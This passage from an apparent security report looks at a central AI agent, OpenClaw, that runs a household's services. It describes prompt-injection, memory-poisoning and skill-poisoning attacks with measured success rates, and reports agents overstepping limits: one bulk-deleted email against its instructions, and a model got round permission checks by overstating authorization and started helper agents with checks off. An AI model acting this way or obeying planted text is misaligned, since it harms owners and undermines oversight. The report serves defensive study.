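Willison attributes the risk of data theft to three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. An attacker needs the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, the private data to have something to steal, and the external communication to get it out.

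The last condition is easy to meet by accident. An agent can fetch a web address with data inside it, load an image from such an address, or offer the owner a link to click.

A single tool server can meet all three conditions. In an attack that researchers described in May 2025, someone visits a public GitHub project and posts a bug report containing hidden instructions. When a user asks an agent to check the open reports, the agent follows those instructions, opening the user's private projects and publishing their contents in a public change request. Ganesan traces the damage to one token that covered every project the user could reach. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, describe prompt injection under these conditions as a way around authorization, because it lets attackers use the agent to do things they have no permission to do.

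Services that are safe separately can also meet the conditions when combined. In the example household, the feed reader takes in outsiders' text but holds nothing private and cannot send anything. The household accounts hold private data, but no outsider can write to them. The family website can publish, but it has no secrets. An agent with tools for all three could read an instruction planted in an article, open the accounts and publish them on the website. None of the three services has a flaw that its developers could fix. Willison notes that companies usually respond to such attacks on their own products by blocking the route through which data gets out, but they cannot do this for people who combine tools themselves.

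Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises designers to give an agent no more than two of three properties within a session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session begins with a fresh context.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | exposure to untrusted content | A: can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | access to private data | B: can access sensitive systems or private data |
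| Effect | can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out | C: can change state or communicate externally |
| If all three hold | avoid the combination | require human approval or another reliable check |

"Change state" means altering something, such as deleting a photo or unlocking a door. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the addition because the trifecta covers only theft. Later, posting as simonw in a forum thread also titled *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without B. For example, a planted instruction could make the household's agent publish insults on the family website without touching any private data.

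Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The obvious design for the household's central agent loads tools for all 20 services, which gives it A, B and C in every session. Even this limited rule would then require supervision whenever the agent acts.

### Counting the routes in the example household

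A route for theft consists of a service that brings in the attacker's text, a service that holds the data and a service that can send it out. If the household gave each of its 20 services an isolated agent, with its own credential and memory and no shell, a single service would have to fill all three roles. Only email and the shared calendar can, so there would be 2 routes. With one shared agent, any of the 5 services that bring in outsiders' text can combine with any of the 12 that hold private data and any of the 4 that can send data out, which makes 5 × 12 × 4 = 240 routes.

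| | 20 isolated agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Services whose incoming text could start a theft | 2 | 5 |
| Services that could lose private data | 2 | 12 |
| Services that could carry the data out | 2 | 4 |
| Routes for theft | 2 | 240 |

Because the numbers multiply, a new service can add many routes at once. A twenty-first service that only holds private data adds 5 × 4 = 20 routes, and one that can only send data out adds 5 × 12 = 60. Under isolation, neither would add any. Removing one condition entirely eliminates every route, because the total is zero if any of the three numbers is zero.

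Having 120 times as many routes to a theft does not make the shared agent 120 times as likely to suffer one, because all 240 routes pass through the same model. A model that ignores a planted instruction in an email will probably ignore the same words in a calendar invitation. Some routes are also harder to use than others. Anyone can email the family, but getting them to save a particular web page takes luck or patience.

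All private data also counts equally in this total. Removing the agent's access to the password manager lowers the total only from 240 to 5 × 11 × 4 = 220, but it may be the owner's most valuable single change, because the manager probably also holds logins for banks and other outside accounts. Access to email similarly extends the agent's reach to outside accounts. In Willison's example, a malicious email contains instructions for the agent to forward the owner's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them.

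The second row of the table is more informative than the last about the damage one successful attack can do. A planted email can expose the mailbox if email has its own agent, but 12 services if the agent is shared.

An attacker who only wants to change or delete data needs even less access than one who wants to steal it, because nothing has to be sent out. Suppose each of the 20 services has at least one tool that changes or deletes something, and five of the services take in text from outside. A shared agent then creates 5 × 20 = 100 combinations of entry point and target, compared with 5 when each service has its own agent that can damage only that service.

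### When attackers can try again

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, *p* would have to be about 1 in 2,000. Willison makes the same point by calling 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

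Pooling affects both the number of useful attempts and the harm from each success. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five services containing text from outsiders brings in one attack a month and that *p* is 0.01. With isolated agents, only the attacks through email and the calendar can lead to theft, so there are 24 such attacks a year and a 21% chance that at least one succeeds. With a shared agent, all 60 attacks can lead to theft, and the chance rises to 45%.

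The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same, and neither is quite true. A model that rejects one copy of an email will probably reject most of the others, so a hundred copies are not a hundred independent attempts. In the extreme case, where a given text either always works or never does, the chance stays at 1% however often the attacker sends it. An attacker who varies the text and learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Researchers did this and got past 12 published defences, according to Willison's summary of their work. But an outsider who emails a household may get no reply to learn from, which makes improvement slower.

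The value of *p* also varies greatly between models and set-ups. Willison reports that Anthropic's coding agent withstood all 720 attempts in a commissioned test in July 2026. If those attempts were independent, a true *p* of about 0.4% would still produce no successes 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A perfect score in a test of that size therefore does not show that an owner can safely ignore what the credentials can reach.

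### What a mistake can reach

OpenAI recommends asking what an agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most serious outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. This applies to mistakes as much as to attacks. If an agent can delete files without approval, that outcome can be worse than you would expect from the number of services it can reach.

Suppose the server's disk is nearly full and the owner asks the agent to make room. Someone working only in the photo library might delete the wrong album, but the backup on the local disk would still have it. An agent with tools for both services could delete photos that look like duplicates and then remove old backups because they take up the most space. The owner made backups so that one mistake could not destroy both copies. Giving the agent permission to delete from both places removes that protection, even though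 each permission may look reasonable on its own.

### Many keys in one file

A central agent's credentials must be stored where the software can find them, often in a readable file. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported that many MCP programs stored long-term keys in plain text, including official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. On a Mac, every user and program on the machine could read the settings file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Some owners typed keys into the chat instead, and Cursor and Windsurf saved those conversations in files that were just as readable. Trail of Bits, a security company, lists four ways an attacker could get at such files: malware, a flaw in another program, another user account on the same computer, and automatic backups to cloud storage.

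The same year, Oliveira and Fiser examined the source code of 19,402 MCP servers in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, a study for the security company Trend Micro. They found that 9,294 (48%) recommended passing secrets through a ".env" file, which holds settings in plain text. The usual alternative was to store them in another plain text file. Both methods tend to gather the keys for many services in one place.

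More recent figures suggest that the practice has continued. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that many frameworks still guide developers to keep keys unencrypted. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, temporary tokens. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files published on GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked.

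Malware can steal an agent's pooled credentials even if it wasn't designed to target agents. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock described how an infostealer, a program that copies files and passwords, infected an OpenClaw user's computer. The malware searched broadly for sensitive file types and folder names, and collected the gateway's access token, the private key that identified the user's device, and the agent's memory files. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), the token could let an attacker connect to the agent remotely if the gateway was reachable from outside. The attacker would then have access to every connected service without needing the separate keys. OpenClaw 2.0 has since added a secret store.

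Choosing tools carefully does not fully protect credential files. A local MCP server normally runs with the user's file permissions, whatever its tools are supposed to do. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 150 cases in which an attacker who controlled a tool's input could make the server reach files outside its intended area. If a household keeps all its keys in one file, a flaw in its least important MCP server could therefore expose the credentials for its most important service.

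### Memory that carries instructions between services

The route count assumes that the attacker's text and the private data appear in the same conversation, but they don't have to if the agent has long-term memory. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that place a rule in that memory, where the agent can retrieve it long after the original source is gone.

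In the example household, the agent might summarise a saved web page on Monday and store a note from it that tax documents should always go to a certain address, which belongs to an attacker. On Thursday, the owner asks the agent to send last year's tax papers to the accountant. The agent loads the note from its memory and adds the attacker's address. Nothing from outside the house enters Thursday's conversation, so the owner has little reason to be suspicious.

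This also weakens the protection the Rule of Two gets from separate sessions. A fresh context excludes a web page the agent read on Monday, but that doesn't help if the software loads Monday's notes. This is why the isolated agents in the route count needed separate memories.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that stored conversations can carry planted content from one chat channel or user to another. If the family members share one memory, an instruction that arrives through a teenager's group chat could influence a later answer to a parent.

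### Logs that name the wrong person

If the agent uses the owner's account, each service logs the agent's actions as the owner's, which makes it harder for the owner to find out what happened after an attack or a mistake. itlackey.dev's *Your AI Assistant Is Running As You* says that the agent's actions become indistinguishable from the owner's, and Ganesan lists missing attribution as one of the four basic ways agents' credentials fail.

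Suppose 300 photos are missing, and the photo library's log shows that the owner's account deleted them on Tuesday night. The owner may have deleted them by accident, the agent may have misunderstood a request from one of the children, or it may have followed an instruction planted in an email. Each calls for a very different response. If the owner cannot rule out an attack, the cautious response is to replace all of the agent's roughly 25 secrets, because any of the services could have been involved.

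If the agent has its own account on each service, the logs separate its actions from the owner's, but they still don't show which message or document led to an action. OpenAI recommends records that connect the person who started a task with the agent, the task, the action and its effect. Most of that information exists only in the agent's software, whose records may not be trustworthy. In their comparison with operating systems, Li and colleagues observe that the agent writes its own audit log. An attacker who can direct an agent with access to its own files might also be able to alter that log.

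### The case that pooling can help

Keeping services separate also has risks. Someone who runs 20 services has 20 login pages to protect and 20 programs to update. If they reuse one password for five services, it is already a pooled credential, because a leak from one service opens the other four. People are also slow to replace exposed secrets. When GitGuardian rechecked leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Separate connections also create more chances for error. Red Hat describes many MCP servers that accepted requests from any device on the local network without a password.

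A single component can be easier to look after. Oliveira and Fiser suggest that administrators consider secured central access instead of many unmanaged configurations, and OpenAI says a credential manager makes access easier to review and revoke. An owner who suspects an attack can stop one gateway faster than 20 separate integrations.

If each of 20 separately managed services has an independent 2% chance of a break-in per year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If a single gateway is the only way in and has the same 2% chance, break-ins are much rarer, but each one exposes all 20 services. Either way, an average of 0.4 services are compromised per year. Pooling reduces that average only if the owner protects the gateway better than the separate services. Even then, one break-in that reaches the photos, the backups and the password manager together can do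 more harm than three separate break-ins in different years.

A central agent usually adds to the existing risks without replacing any, because the services it manages can still be reached directly. Immich and Nextcloud, for example, keep their own login pages and phone apps because the family still uses them. The agent can offset some of the added risk by helping with updates, but that job does not require access to the family's email or accounts.

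The central components that security specialists recommend, such as credential managers, follow fixed rules, while a chat agent's model can change its behaviour in response to an email. Li and colleagues apply a long-established standard for access control, which requires a check that nobody can bypass or tamper with and that others can verify. Rules written into a model's instructions meet none of these requirements.

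Pooled keys can meet the standard better if a separate program holds them. In Ganesan's design, the model can request actions but never receives the keys. The separate program checks each request against limits that a person has signed, refers high-risk actions to that person, and records each decision in a log that the agent cannot write to. Because all credentialed requests pass through this program, pooling lets the owner see them in one place. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and a planted instruction could still cause the agent to misuse any action within the signed limits.

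## What have tests and incidents shown about attacks and mistakes?

Researchers have attacked live agents and measured how often planted instructions work. Success rates range from near zero to 100%, depending on the model and on where the attacker's text arrives. Agents have also caused damage without an attacker, most famously when one deleted a Meta safety researcher's email.

### From a calendar invitation to the boiler

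An early demonstration targeted a company's assistant rather than a self-hosted agent. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini, which can read a user's email, calendar and files and control devices at home. They sent the target an email or calendar invitation with instructions in the subject line. The attack took effect only when the user asked Gemini about recent messages or upcoming events and it read the planted text. In some of the demonstrations, Gemini then opened the windows or turned on the boiler in the user's flat.

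Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. In some, the assistant deleted calendar events, leaked the contents of emails or started a video call that filmed the user. They assessed each threat by its likelihood and the harm it could do, and rated 73% of them high to critical. They considered an open window more serious than a running boiler because a burglar could climb in. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

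Nassi and colleagues informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. That June, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

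The example household has the same combination of services. Its agent reads a calendar that strangers can write to, and it can also control the heating. If a stranger used a calendar entry to make the agent change the heating, that would be a change of state, which the Rule of Two covers and the lethal trifecta does not.

### Attacks on a working OpenClaw installation

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured success rates on a real agent. In spring 2026 they installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it a shell, a browser, a Gmail account, test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a folder of invented personal files, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Because the accounts were live, the researchers could check whether an email had been sent or a payment had gone through.

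The attacker's text could arrive in seven places: a group chat on each of the three chat services, an email, a document on the server, a web tutorial and a code repository. The attacker had one of five goals:

- find wallet files and email them out
- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run an unknown program
- send a summary of the private inbox to a stranger
- transfer cryptocurrency

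The researchers presented these goals in 12 ways, such as putting the goal at the end of an ordinary checklist or adding an invented record of approvals. Some combinations of goal and presentation didn't make sense, and excluding them left 169 cases.

In the email cases, the owner asked the agent to check the five latest emails and reply. The document and tutorial cases began with similarly ordinary requests. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker achieved their goal. A language model judged this from the full record of the session, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent mail, transactions and firewall settings.

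| Where the text arrived | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Document on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
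| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without group chats, the attack success rate falls to 3 in 154, or about 2%, for Claude but only to 23% for Gemini. A household that keeps its agent out of group chats would therefore gain much more from choosing its model carefully than the bottom row suggests.

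Group-chat attacks always worked, and Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. In the model's context, the software labelled tool results as tool results, but it gave messages from anyone in a group the same "user" label as the owner's messages. The model therefore had no reliable way to tell a stranger from the owner. OpenClaw also let any group member address the agent by default, so the attack worked even from an account that could not message it privately.

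Suppose the owner in the example household adds the agent to a group chat that includes a teenager's friends. Under the tested settings, any of those friends could give the agent instructions that look like the owner's. A better model would not fix this, because the software removes the distinction between the owner's messages and other people's before the model reads them.

In the repository attacks, by contrast, the harmful instructions were in program code that ran when the agent installed or loaded the package, so the model did not need to read or obey any planted text. Because there were only four cases, the researchers regard this result as a warning rather than an estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

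An attack that failed all 50 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the zeros in the table don't prove immunity. The email result matters most to the household because email is the easiest route for outsiders to use. Email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, so an attacker who sent a few dozen varied emails would have had a fair chance against most of these models.

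### A defence that stopped every tested attack

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first layer searches text before the model reads it, looking for suspicious patterns such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or reveal secrets. The second layer examines each tool call before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It applies fixed rules to the tool, the values in the call and what has already happened in the session. It can therefore treat reading a folder differently from sending the folder's contents to an outside address, even if both use the shell.

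The researchers combined standard rules with seven written for this installation, which covered sensitive resources such as the wallet's credentials. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. They also ran 123 harmless tasks from PinchBench, a set of everyday jobs for OpenClaw agents. Of the 899 tool calls in those tasks, the defence stopped nine (1.00%), holding eight for review and blocking one.

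That is one interruption for about every 14 tasks. A family that makes 20 requests a day would see about three interruptions every two days if its requests resembled these tasks. The real number could be higher, because many of the tools in PinchBench fell outside the seven special rules, and Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent has more sensitive resources to protect. A household with 12 services that hold private data would need many more rules than a test server with one wallet.

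The researchers warn that the result does not show that the defence protects against attacks in general. They wrote its rules for the kinds of attack in their own test and tried it with only one model. The figure of zero also depends on the owner rejecting every action that the defence held for review. An owner who approves a disguised request out of habit would let the attack through.

### Poisoned skills, profiles and memory

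In the LivePI tests, the attacker tried to achieve the goal in one session. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, studied attacks that change what an agent keeps between sessions. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with live connections to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. The attacker first changed the agent's stored files, and then a routine-looking request in a separate session triggered the harmful action. In a few variants, both steps took place in one conversation.

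The researchers poisoned the agent's memory, skills and identity files. Skills can include programs as well as text, and identity files describe the agent's character, its owner and its operating rules. The 12 scenarios included sending out a passport scan, a medical record or work emails, refunding all recent payments, and permanently deleting emails. The researchers ran each case five times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

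| Model | Nothing poisoned | Skills poisoned | Identity files poisoned | Memory poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

Even without any poisoning, the agents carried out the harmful action in 10.0% to 36.7% of runs. Poisoning memory had the largest effect on average. In one example, the attacker added a false note saying that the owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. When later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent treated the request as routine and issued the refunds. Without the note, it had asked for confirmation. False entries in the owner's profile worked similarly, by making an attacker's address look like one the owner had already approved.

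Poisoned skills were hard to stop because the models often didn't read the programs inside them. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 3.3% of runs when a skill described it in text, but in 100% when a program in the skill performed it. GPT-5.4 sometimes inspected the program and refused to run it, so the harmful action was carried out in a smaller share of its program runs, 77.1%.

These figures describe what can happen after an attacker has got quite far. For the memory and identity attacks, the researchers sent the agent a message asking it to change its files. For the skill attacks, they assumed that the owner had installed the harmful skill. An outsider would first have to get past the household's allowlist, find another route such as an open group chat, or persuade the owner to install something. The test does not measure how often an outsider would succeed. Once a message arrived,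 though, agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories.

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model most vulnerable to poisoning. They added safety facts to its memory, safety rules to its identity files, or a skill with a checklist to complete before acting. The checklist worked best, reducing the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5% and of identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%. Skill attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time because the hidden programs bypassed the checklist. Installing the checklist made little difference unless it was also loaded at the start of each session.

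The researchers also tested an instruction telling the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. They then sent matched sets of malicious and legitimate requests. The legitimate ones included recording a refund policy or a contact's details. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious requests that changed the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate requests that did so fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

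The agents had almost stopped making changes of any kind, rather than learning to recognise malicious ones. In the example household, the agent would be nearly as reluctant to store the accountant's new address as an attacker's. The test counted an update as blocked if the file had not changed after the request, so the owner could presumably still save each update by approving it afterwards. But the agent would no longer learn the family's preferences without supervision.

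### How much newer models have improved

The developers of the commercial models in these tests have since released newer ones and report large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) says the company's latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be informative, so OpenAI trained another model to find new attacks.

The same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that resistance to prompt injection had improved more than any other aspect of agent safety the company tested. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the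 company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection test.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of those planted in outside content, the kind that matters most for a central agent. If a household received 24 such attacks, each with an independent failure rate of nearly 3% for the model's defense, at least one would succeed about half the time.

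Assuming that repeated attacks are independent can overstate the risk. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would almost certainly have included a success, but the measured chance of at least one success was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the model's safety depended heavily on what it was connected to.

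A test of current models had similar results. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on controlling a robot arm through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Eleven of the 36 tasks contained instructions planted in emails, software updates or the output of the robot's own software. In every configuration, nine or ten of the 11 attacks succeeded, and no model refused or asked for confirmation. Nine succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, which had scored 97.13% in OpenAI's test.

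The difference probably comes partly from the kind of attack. One of the planted emails gave a false limit for how far a joint could turn, and the agent changed the robot's settings to match. A false limit looks more like technical information than a stranger's command. A model trained to ignore commands in emails may still believe false facts in them, especially if the user has asked it to deal with those emails. In the example household, a message that appears to come from the heating firm could give a wrong temperature limit for the boiler.

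Sun and Zhang wrote the tasks by hand and ran the injection attacks in simulation, so their rates don't predict how often a home agent would fail. The rates do show that a high score on a general benchmark may not carry over to a new combination of services. *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4.

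Newer models can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. Several of the LivePI attacks used such claims.

### Why the rates do not transfer directly to a household

None of these tests covers dozens of home services at once. Zhao and colleagues gave their agent email, chat, files, the web and a wallet. Wang and colleagues connected three services, and Nassi and colleagues attacked an assistant that worked mostly with Google's own services. The tests also don't show how often an attack would succeed across the example household's 240 possible routes for theft, or whether an agent with 55 tools would follow planted text more often than one with five.

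All the success rates apply only once an attack has arrived. A household's risk also depends on how many attackers try, which laboratory tests can't measure. A family that receives no attacks in a year has no successful ones, even with a weak model. But an attack that takes little effort to send to thousands of addresses could reach homes that nobody would bother to target individually.

The tested systems are also out of date. The LivePI tests used an OpenClaw version from March 2026, five months before version 2.0. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for even the models in the company's September system card. A newer model may well follow fewer instructions in emails, but it won't by itself correct the labels in a group chat or stop a hidden program that it never reads.

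Many households also don't use the strongest models. The homelab owner described earlier uses Mistral Small, and others run models on their own hardware to keep their data at home. The 2.0% rate for Opus 5 can't be assumed to apply to those models, since rates in the LivePI test ranged from 0% to 50% across models for the same set of planted documents.

### A mass deletion without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request included the words "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it to end its processes.

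Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a conversation that no longer fits in the model's context. The shortened version left out the instruction to wait. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but was not sure whether she had missed one.

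Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and that the post about it received almost 10 million views. Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) and Windows Central both say it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

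If Yue's explanation is right, the small inbox was a poor test because it never filled the context. The instruction to wait was only part of the conversation, so the software could drop it without removing the agent's permission to delete email. Afterwards, the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory to get explicit approval in future. That rule is more durable than a chat message, but the model still has to read and follow it. If the software itself required approval before each deletion, the safeguard would not depend on the model remembering an instruction.

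A central agent makes this kind of mistake more likely, because text from more services fills the context faster and triggers compaction sooner. In the disk-space example, the family could lose both copies of its photos if compaction dropped the instruction to leave the backups alone.

Newer models appear to follow limits better, but they still sometimes work around them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. But when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task each time, and such cases made up fewer than 0.01% (1 in 10,000) of the monitored completions.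 If a completion is one pass through the model, a family that makes 20 requests a day, each taking four passes, would reach 10,000 completions in about four months.

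## What happens when the central agent's own software is flawed, exposed or down?

A central agent can fail even if nobody misleads the model, because the software around the model has bugs, accepts network connections, needs updates and sometimes stops working. Researchers have studied these ordinary failures most closely in OpenClaw.

### Where the 470 flaws were

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a program, and it usually names the version that fixes it. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, people filed 470 advisories against OpenClaw, about six a day. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, sorted them by the part of the system containing the flaw. They also worked out at which of six stages of an attack, from first access to final damage, an intruder could use each part.

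| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

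The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones. Seven were rated critical and 47 high, together making up 45% of its total. The gateway checks everything that connects to the agent, passes messages between the other parts and keeps the queue of commands waiting for approval. Someone who takes it over can therefore read the family's chats, send commands to the host and approve them. In the example household, a flaw in the gateway can expose all 20 services, even if none of them has a bug.

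The chat channels had almost as many advisories because OpenClaw had a separate adapter for each of 15 chat platforms, and each adapter checked senders in its own way. Many adapters had the same flaw. Of the 35 channel advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined in detail, 13 concerned allowlists that accepted a name the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, any user could pass the check by changing their display name to one on the list. On Telegram, if a friend on the allowlist gave up their username, whoever claimed it next would get the friend's access to the agent.

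Both platforms also give each account a permanent identifier, and the corrected adapters accept only that. The homelab owner whose allowlist contains a numeric Telegram ID had already avoided the mistake. OpenClaw's automated tests had not caught the mistake because they confirmed that matching by name worked.

Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. The low count doesn't make prompt injection a minor problem, because a developer can't report, fix and close a model's tendency to follow planted text the way they can a missing check in the code.

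### How smaller flaws added up to full control

Each severity rating covers only one flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues traced how an attacker with no credentials could combine three flaws, each rated moderate or high, to run any command on the host.

The first two flaws let a request set the address the software used to contact the gateway. The software sent its access token whenever it opened that connection, so an attacker could collect the token by supplying their own address. The third flaw let anyone with the token edit the list of commands that run without approval, so the attacker could add a command and then have the host run it.

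Each flaw came from an assumption that seems reasonable on its own. One part of the software relied on other parts to supply only safe addresses. Another treated permission to run commands as permission to change the rules for running them. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all three flaws, but an owner who updated only for critical advisories would have left the whole chain unpatched.

OpenClaw also passed its sandbox's container settings to Docker without checking them, so a harmful setting could give the sandboxed program access to the Docker socket and, through it, to the rest of the machine. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from this that the original isolation came from Docker's defaults, not from anything OpenClaw enforced.

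GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a later flaw that an attacker could exploit by misleading the model. The gateway let the model change some of OpenClaw's settings and blocked changes to others through a list that developers maintained by hand, but the list fell behind as they added new settings. A model under an attacker's influence could then save unsafe changes to command execution, network behaviour or credential forwarding, and those changes would survive a restart.

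The record, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, lists the flaw as high severity and 2026.4.23 as the first fixed version. OpenClaw now lets the model change only a short list of settings, so new settings are protected by default. Updating prevents further changes of this kind, but an owner would still have to look for any that the model had already saved.

The total of 470 advisories reflects the attention OpenClaw received as much as its quality. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in the second half of February, while developers were still fixing the first batch. A little-known rival with five advisories may have had fewer people examining its code. An advisory doesn't show that anyone used the flaw against a real owner.

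### What users and developers reported

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), of York University in Toronto, studied complaints and bug reports instead of advisories in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*. They collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw from 13 Reddit forums, dated between January and July 2026. Two language models screened the posts, and both flagged the same 1,218 as possibly relevant to security. People then read those posts and kept 162 that described a concrete concern. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub project.

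They matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One report could contain several weaknesses, and they counted 521 instances of 59 types in total. Failures of access control, such as an open gateway or an agent with excessive permissions, made up 35%. Exposure of private information accounted for 18%, and failure to separate untrusted content from instructions or commands accounted for 17%.

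Some of the posts describe losses that involved no attacker. One user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another user, who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

The researchers also went through 1,787 comments on the Reddit posts and found 543 suggestions for reducing the risk, which they grouped into seven strategies.

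| Strategy that users suggested | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
| Isolate the agent from the rest of the machine | 17% |
| Monitor and record its actions | 14% |
| Check skills and plugins before trusting them | 12% |
| Protect and restrict credentials | 10% |
| Require a person's approval | 10% |
| Restrict network access | 10% |

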